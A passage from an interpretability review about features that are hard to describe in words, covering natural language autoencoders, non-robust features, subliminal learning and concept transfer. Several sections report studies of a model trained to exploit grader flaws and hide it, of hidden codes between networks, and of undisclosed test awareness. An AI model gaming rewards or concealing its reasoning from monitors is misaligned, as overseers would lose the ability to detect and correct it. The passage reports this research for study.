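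*Two Examples of Useful, Non-Robust Features* (Goh, 2019) raises the possibility that a useful, non-robust feature could consist of a robust, useful feature added to a fragile, useless one. For example, a unit might respond to the shape of a dog plus some meaningless noise. The label "dog" would then correctly describe everything that makes the unit useful. Ilyas and colleagues argue that such features can't explain their second experiment, because a classifier trained on the useless part would not work on normal images. But these features may well exist alongside useful features that are themselves fragile, and an adversarial test of a single unit could easily fail to distinguish the two.

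### Monkey neurons and human judgements

Sensitivity to adversarial examples seems to differ only in degree between machines and brains, though it is often presented as a difference in kind. Guo and colleagues (2022) developed a way to attack the responses of neurons in the monkey visual system directly. They found that small, deliberately chosen changes to an image could shift the neurons' responses, and that the neurons were about as sensitive as units in adversarially trained networks.

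This gives some support to studies that base a digital twin of V4 on an adversarially trained network. It also suggests that the mislabelling problem is smaller for monkey neurons than for units in ordinary classifiers. The problem remains, though, because the twin and the neuron may be sensitive to different changes.

People are slightly sensitive to these changes too. Veerabadran and colleagues (2023) showed participants pairs of images, each slightly altered towards a different class, and asked which looked more like a particular class, such as a cat. Participants chose the image altered towards that class more often than chance, even though neither picture showed a cat. The effect is a modest bias, much weaker than the complete change of answer in a network.

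Some of the information in non-robust features evidently reaches human perception, which complicates the claim that these features are imperceptible. But a participant who leans towards one picture may not know why. If so, people's answers over many forced choices could help to detect that a unit responds to such a pattern long before anyone could describe it.

### From pixels to text

The argument applies less directly to language models. A photograph can change invisibly, but text changes by whole tokens, which a reader can see. The simulator in a standard pipeline also reads the text itself rather than a caption, so it can make different predictions for two texts with activations of 0.2 and 4.2. The bound would apply only if the simulator had to work from a summary, or if the description gave it no reason to treat the two texts differently.

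A small change is also harder to define for text than for images. Adding the word "not" is a single edit, but it can reverse the meaning of a sentence. Ilyas and colleagues experimented on image classifiers, and a text version of their experiments would need another way to guarantee that the changes preserve meaning.

Small edits to a text can greatly change how researchers interpret a language model's activations. Li, Srinivas and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Adversarial Robustness of Concept Representations in Sparse Autoencoders*, searched for a single token to replace or add that would change which sparse autoencoder (SAE) directions were active. They succeeded in most of the situations they tested, without notably affecting the language model's activations. In one example, replacing one token doubled the overlap between the active directions for two unrelated texts. The fragility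 therefore seems to lie largely in the SAE. A description of an SAE direction could be accurate on ordinary text but fail after one odd token, even if the language model processes the text much as before.

The other half of the argument carries over more easily, because it needs only a correlation in the data. If a unit tracks some statistical regularity that usually accompanies legal text, such as an unusual mix of common words, its top excerpts will all be legal text and the explainer will write "legal text". Every token is visible, so a careful explainer could in principle find the regularity and test it by rewriting the excerpts, but it may not do so. For models that also take images as input, the original problem applies in full, at least to any unit that responds to the image.

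## What else is hard to put into words

Non-robust features are probably not the only ones that are hard to describe in ordinary language. One way to look for others is to turn a network's activations into text, rebuild the activations from that text alone, and measure how much is lost. Researchers at Anthropic published a method for this in May 2026.

Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) call the method a natural language autoencoder (NLA) in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*. An NLA describes one whole activation vector h, the list of numbers a language model computes at one layer for one token, whereas the usual automated pipeline describes one unit's responses to many inputs.

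### From activations to text and back

An NLA consists of two language models, both adapted from the model under study. The verbalizer receives h in place of a word in its prompt and writes a description z of fewer than 500 tokens. The reconstructor, a copy of the model's layers up to the one that produced h, reads z and outputs an estimate ĥ(z). Training minimizes the average squared error

L = E‖h − ĥ(z)‖².

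The reconstructor learns by ordinary regression, and the verbalizer learns by reinforcement learning. The verbalizer samples several descriptions of the same activation, and training makes the ones that lead to smaller reconstruction errors more likely.

This loss doesn't require z to be readable, so the researchers added a warm start and a penalty. For the warm start, they cut passages of text off at random points and asked Claude Opus 4.5 to summarize what a language model would need to keep track of to predict the next words. Before reinforcement learning, the verbalizer learned to write these summaries from the activations, and the reconstructor learned to produce the activations from the summaries. The penalty applies during reinforcement learning. As Šekrst and Geld (2026) explain in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, it increases as the verbalizer's next-token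 probabilities move away from those it had after the warm start, which keeps the descriptions close to their original style.

In early experiments without the warm start, some runs ended in garbled text even though reconstruction improved. Text can therefore carry information about an activation that a human reader can't understand.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues measure success by the fraction of variance explained,

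FVE = 1 − L / E‖h − h̄‖²,

where h̄ is the average activation. Always guessing the average gives 0, and perfect reconstruction gives 1. The warm start alone usually reached 0.3 to 0.4. After full training, the NLAs for three Claude models reached 0.6 to 0.8.

### Why the missing part is not simply unverbalizable

It is tempting to conclude that the missing 20–40% of the variance can't be put into words. But the error has two sources:

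L = E‖h − E[h | z]‖² + E‖E[h | z] − ĥ(z)‖².

Here E[h | z] is the average of all the activations that could have led to the description z, which is the best possible guess of h from the text. The distance between h and this guess comes from what the text doesn't specify about h. The distance between the guess and ĥ(z) is the reconstructor's error, which doesn't measure the limits of language. The first distance isn't a pure measure of those limits either, because it includes everything that the verbalizer could have written but didn't.

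More training would probably have raised FVE further. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that FVE grew roughly with the logarithm of the number of training steps, and they chose how long to train in each case for practical reasons. For Gemma-3-27B, an open model, raising FVE from 0.38 to 0.71 took a day and a half on 16 specialized processors.

The layer an NLA reads also affects its descriptions. In one test, the researchers used a version of Claude that others had trained to exploit known flaws in the system that scored its answers, and to hide that it did so. When an NLA read a layer just before the middle of the model, its descriptions often mentioned such flaws. Descriptions from NLAs that read a layer two-thirds of the way through did not, although they did mention some of the specific habits that resulted from the training.

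SAE directions also seem harder to describe at some depths than at others. Meng and colleagues trained a language model to describe an SAE direction from the direction alone, without example texts. With the same amount of training data, its descriptions of directions in Gemma-3-27B agreed with reference labels 48.1% of the time at layer 16 and 24.5% at layer 53. However, the reference labels came from texts that activate each direction. If late directions mostly affect the output, as Arad and colleagues found, those labels may be a poor standard for judging descriptions of them.

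In *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, Bazzani and Mossing (2026) give three reasons why information might not reach the text. It may be absent from the activation, it may add too little to reconstruction for training to reward it, or the verbalizer may not have learned to report it yet. They trained NLAs on Qwen3-8B, a small open model, and found signs that training rewards some information too little. Early in training, the descriptions became better at revealing when a book was written and which technique the model might have used on a maths problem. Although both are easy to put into words, the descriptions later got worse at revealing them, even as reconstruction continued to improve.

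FVE also treats variance as a measure of importance. Suppose the topic of a passage accounts for 70% of an activation's variance, the likely next word for 29.9%, and whether the model is about to give a false answer for 0.1%. A text that conveyed only the topic and the next word could reach an FVE of 0.999 while omitting the information about the false answer, which an investigator most wants to know.

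A high FVE can also overstate how much the text describes. Since the reconstructor is built from the model's own layers, it could recompute much of an activation from a quotation of the original passage, even if the text never describes what the activation represents. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues saw some quoting, though it didn't dominate. The 60–80% figure is therefore neither an upper nor a lower limit on how much of an activation words can describe.

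### Hidden codes and false claims

If the verbalizer and reconstructor had developed a private code, rewording the descriptions should disrupt it. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues paraphrased the descriptions, shuffled their points and translated them into French. Each change lowered FVE only slightly, and the drop didn't grow during training. Short summaries lowered it much more, but they also removed information. The small drops from rewording are fairly good evidence against a code that depends on particular words or their order.

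A good reconstruction score is only weak evidence that the words in a description mean what they appear to mean. *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (Denamganaï, 2026) proves that no reconstruction score can establish this. Suppose the verbalizer swapped "dog" and "cat" in every description and the reconstructor swapped them back. The reconstructions would be just as good, but a person reading the descriptions would be misled. A paraphrase test might miss the swap if synonyms were swapped too.

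Fraser-Taliente and colleagues checked the claims in NLA descriptions about the text that the model had read. A substantial share were false, and this share stayed roughly constant during training. Claims about the general theme were more reliable than claims about names or details. For a passage about Korean historical records, for example, one description included the name of a source that wasn't in the passage.

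Deleting a true claim from a description usually harmed reconstruction more than deleting a false one, but the difference was too noisy to use for checking individual claims. False claims also helped reconstruction more when they were related to the passage. *Train the Model, Not the Reader* (2026) describes a similar case, in which reconstruction depends on the wording of a false description.

Denamganaï tested how much a reader can learn from the descriptions, using NLAs for two open models and about 190 conversations. Scores run from 0% for a reader with the wrong evidence to 100% for a perfect ranking. Readers scored 58–74% at identifying which conversation a Qwen2.5-7B activation came from. They did much worse at telling a true account of a conversation from versions with one or two altered claims. On this second task, a language model reading the NLA's description scored 12% for Qwen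 and about 25% for Gemma-3-12B, compared with 92–100% when it read the conversation itself.

Denamganaï also checked whether a private code could explain these low scores, by giving the descriptions to a reconstructor from a different NLA. For Qwen, the new reconstructor did no worse than the original. For Gemma, the original did somewhat better, so that NLA may have developed some private conventions, but both NLAs failed to separate true accounts from close alternatives.

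In another test, the models answered multiple-choice questions after seeing a hint, and Denamganaï asked whether the hint had caused the answer. A linear probe, which is a weighted sum of the activation's values fitted to known cases, could detect whether it had. The NLA descriptions never mentioned the hint. "The hint caused the answer" is an ordinary sentence, so the descriptions left this out for some reason other than a lack of words.

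Bazzani and Mossing found that neither longer training nor changes to their NLA improved results on a similar test with Qwen3-8B. They suggest that activations may hold little information about what a model would have done without the hint. Denamganaï's probe results suggest otherwise for the two models covered, though the tasks differed.

Some of the false claims are avoidable. Bazzani and Mossing made the descriptions substantially more accurate by rewarding true claims and penalizing false ones during a short final phase of training. When they did this throughout a long training run, the descriptions became vague and hedged.

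### Identifying a state without explaining it

Šekrst and Geld object that even a description that allows excellent reconstruction may not explain anything. They imagine a description saying that a state is active on words like "sorry" and "unfortunately", and that the model is deciding to soften bad news. The list of words may be enough for the reconstructor to find the right activation. The claim about softening bad news could then be false or missing with little or no effect on the score. In their terms, the description identifies the state, but its account of what the state does is untested.

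Fraser-Taliente and colleagues do have evidence beyond the score. They edited descriptions, rebuilt an activation from both versions, and added the difference,

Δ = ĥ(edited text) − ĥ(original text),

to the model's own activation. When Claude Opus 4.6 was about to complete a rhyming couplet, the description mentioned "rabbit" as the likely rhyme. Changing this to "mouse", and the related words to match, made the model end the line with "mouse" or "house" about half the time. In another experiment, the model's instructions stated that even numbers would earn a reward, and the user asked for an odd one. The model almost always gave an even number. Changing "reward" to "penalty" in the description made odd answers more common, and a random change of direction had less effect.

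The second experiment is more persuasive, because the edited words don't name the new answer. Šekrst and Geld accept that the edits had real effects but don't think they support the reconstruction score. The edited word made the reconstructor produce a different activation, and only the change in the model's behaviour showed what that activation does. They also point out that the edit may have worked like a new instruction that even numbers are penalized. The model's original state could then have been a belief about rewards, a record of the instructions, or a tendency towards even numbers.

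Their objection seems right about the score. The experiments show that the reconstructor can turn words into changes that affect the model in roughly the expected way, but they are less direct evidence that the verbalizer's original words were true. They also suggest a practical way to test such words, which Šekrst and Geld recommend. A researcher can edit the part of a description that explains what a state does, add the resulting difference to the model's activation, and check whether the model's behaviour changes as the description implies.

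The same dispute affects one of the main uses of NLAs, checking whether a model treats a situation as a test without saying so. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), a summary for general readers, reports signs of this in the descriptions for 26% of problems in a well-known coding test, compared with less than 1% of real conversations. The signs became rarer when researchers made test questions more realistic. Šekrst and Geld reply that a state tracking how artificial a prompt looks would give the same results, even if it didn't amount to a belief about being tested.

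NLAs can still reveal things that other methods miss. Qwen3-8B predicted essay writers' native language more accurately from NLA descriptions than from the essays themselves. In Anthropic's test with the deliberately flawed Claude model, an automated investigator without access to the training data found the hidden motive in 12–15% of attempts with an NLA and in less than 3% without one.

In December 2026, Lindsey warned in *Interpretability team priorities update* that reading a model's outputs and written reasoning may catch fewer problems as more of its thinking goes unwritten, making it more urgent to improve, evaluate and deploy tools that inspect activations directly. NLAs are one such tool, but Anthropic reads their descriptions for themes rather than single claims, and tries to confirm findings with independent methods before fully trusting them. The published tests also support using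 the descriptions as leads to check by other means.

### Numbers on a curve

Some features have an exact description that ordinary words don't readily supply. Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, studied how three medium-sized language models represent the numbers from 0 to 99. They found that a number's activations lie close to a helix, a curve that moves steadily forward while going round in circles. They describe the position of a number a on this curve by a itself and by pairs of values

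cos(2πa/T), sin(2πa/T), for T = 2, 5, 10 and 100.

With T = 10, the last digit goes round like the hand on a ten-hour clock, so adding two numbers means adding their angles. For 27 + 15, seven tenths of a turn plus five tenths makes one full turn and two tenths, so the answer ends in 2. Kantamneni and Tegmark replaced the models' activations for a number with the nearest values on the fitted curve. This preserved much of the models' ability to add, and generally worked better than using other shapes with the same number of parameters. The researchers couldn't fully isolate how the models combine the two angles.

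An automated explainer could easily mislabel part of such a curve. Suppose a unit's activation is cos(2πa/10). It is highest on 0, 10, 20 and so on, so an explainer given only the top examples would write "multiples of ten". If the simulator then predicts 1 for those numbers and 0 for all others, its predictions correlate at 0.47 with the unit's activation over the numbers from 0 to 99. A better description is "highest when the last digit is 0, falling steadily to its lowest at 5". Predictions that fall linearly as the last digit goes from 0 to 5, then rise linearly until it returns to 0, would correlate at 0.99.

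This single unit can therefore be described in words, if the explainer sees the whole range of activations and thinks of last digits. Words are worse at showing how the units work together, while the formula covers all of them at once and also explains the addition.

*When Models Manipulate Manifolds* (2025), by Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues at Anthropic, describes a similar case in counting. When Claude 3.5 Haiku writes text with a fixed line width, it has to track how many characters are already on the line to break the line in the right place. The researchers found that the model represents this count as a position along a curve that occupies only a few dimensions. Each learned direction covers one stretch of the curve, so a label such as "about 40 characters into the line" could be accurate for one of them. But a list of such labels wouldn't show that the directions all represent parts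 of one continuous quantity. It would also leave out how the model uses the curve. Some model components rotate the curve for the current count relative to the curve for the line width, which shows how much room is left.

An NLA's text could leave out this structure even if the reconstruction were perfect. The text "the number 27" may be enough for the reconstructor to find the right point on the helix, though it doesn't mention circles or angles. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues acknowledge that NLAs can't currently reveal the geometry of a model's representations or the algorithms it uses.

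Precise quantities in images can also be hard to put into words. Lad and colleagues suggested this as one reason descriptions of what suppresses V1 neurons often failed, though it is probably not the main one.

### A preference for owls in lists of numbers

In *Subliminal Learning* (2025), Cloud, Le and colleagues found that one language model can pass a trait to another through seemingly unrelated data. They instructed a model, the teacher, to love owls and had it continue lists of random-looking numbers. They removed any output that contained anything other than numbers in the required format. Then they trained a second copy of the original model, the student, on the remaining lists. The student named the owl as its favourite animal about 12% of the time before training and about 60% afterwards.

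It is hard to describe what in the numbers carries the trait, even though the trait itself is easy to put into words. Cloud and colleagues asked language models to detect the trait in the lists, and also showed the lists to a model as examples in its prompt without training it, but neither method revealed the trait. The effect also mostly disappeared when the teacher and student came from different original models, which suggests that the numbers don't contain a general reference to owls that any capable reader could find.

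A short calculation shows how this can happen. Suppose the teacher and student start with the same weights, and a small change Δ to those weights gives the teacher its love of owls. For any input, the teacher's output then changes by about JΔ, where the matrix J describes how the output depends on each weight. If the student takes one small step to reduce its squared error against the teacher's output, its weights change by ηJᵀJΔ, where η is the step size. The overlap between this step and the teacher's own change is

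Δ · (ηJᵀJΔ) = η‖JΔ‖²,

which is never negative. Copying the teacher on any input therefore moves the student in the teacher's direction, or at least not away from it, even if the input has nothing to do with owls. A student with different starting weights has a different J, so the argument no longer applies. Cloud and colleagues prove a more general version of this result. It covers a single small step, so it makes the experiments less surprising but doesn't predict how strong the effect will be after long training.

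Like a non-robust feature, the pattern in the numbers is useful to a network and meaningless to a person. Non-robust features often work across different networks, but this pattern seems to depend on one particular set of starting weights. A few methods have failed to find a short description of the pattern, but one may still exist. It would probably have to refer to the model as well as the numbers.

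The change in the student might be easier to describe. In *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders*, Blasi Núñez, Barmina and colleagues (2026) studied models trained to keep a word secret. They subtracted the original model's activations from those of the secret-keeping model and gave the difference to an NLA. Its descriptions recovered the secret word for most of the models. Applying the same method to a student before and after training would test whether "owl" appears in the NLA's description, even if nothing in the lists of numbers reveals it.

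### Teaching by example and adding new words

If existing words don't fit a feature, researchers can try to enlarge the set of possible answers. Peng and colleagues recommend SAEs for finding unexpected concepts, but they define a concept by its description in natural language. That definition allows surprising combinations of familiar ideas but excludes features that have no such description.

Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap through Concept Discovery and Transfer in AlphaZero*, used examples instead of descriptions. AlphaZero is a program that learned chess by playing against itself, so some of what it learned may have no name in chess books. The researchers took positions in which its search preferred one line of play to another, and looked for a direction v in its activations such that

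v · h(preferred line) ≥ v · h(rejected line)

held across the positions. They preferred directions that used few of the network's units. Next, they checked whether each concept was teachable, by training a weaker version of the network on positions that illustrated it and testing whether its choices improved on new ones. They also kept only directions that seemed more typical of AlphaZero's games than of human ones.

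Four grandmasters then tried to solve puzzles based on these concepts. After studying AlphaZero's solutions, they tried new puzzles, and all four chose AlphaZero's moves more often than before. The puzzles came without a name or definition for the concept, so the players had to learn from the examples. This suggests that people can pick up at least part of a network's concept without a verbal description. But the study had only four players and few puzzles. It also had no comparison group that practised on unrelated positions, so some of the improvement may have come from getting used to AlphaZero's style in general.

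A method based on examples also makes it harder to check what someone has learned. Two players could choose the right moves for different reasons, and researchers could find out only by testing positions where those reasons lead to different moves. The choice of test positions therefore matters, just as the choice of stimuli does when researchers study a neuron.

*We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary* (Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim, 2025) proposes inventing words. The researchers add a new word to a language model's vocabulary and train only the list of numbers that represents it, until requests containing the word produce the desired kind of answer. In their demonstrations, one new word controlled the length of answers and another made repeated answers more varied.

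Such a word lets people refer to something in the model but doesn't tell them what the word means. In a follow-up, *Neologism Learning for Controllability and Self-Verbalization* (2025), Hewitt, Tafjord and colleagues therefore asked models to define their new words in ordinary language. They tested each definition by substituting it for the new word and checking whether the model behaved the same way. Some definitions passed this test, which is stricter than asking whether a definition sounds sensible.

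The follow-up also found what it calls machine-only synonyms, ordinary words that have the same effect as a new word for no reason a person would recognize. For example, one new word produced very short answers, and asking for a "lack" answer also made the model's replies shorter. A definition can therefore pass the replacement test and still mislead a human reader, so researchers also need to check whether people can use it to predict the model's behaviour.

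Most of the new words so far stand for properties that researchers chose in advance, such as short or varied answers. These experiments show that people can teach a model a word for something they already understand. It is harder to create a word for a concept that only the model has, because someone must first find the concept and collect examples of it. Schut and colleagues' search for directions in AlphaZero is one way to do that, and a new word could then name what the examples have in common.
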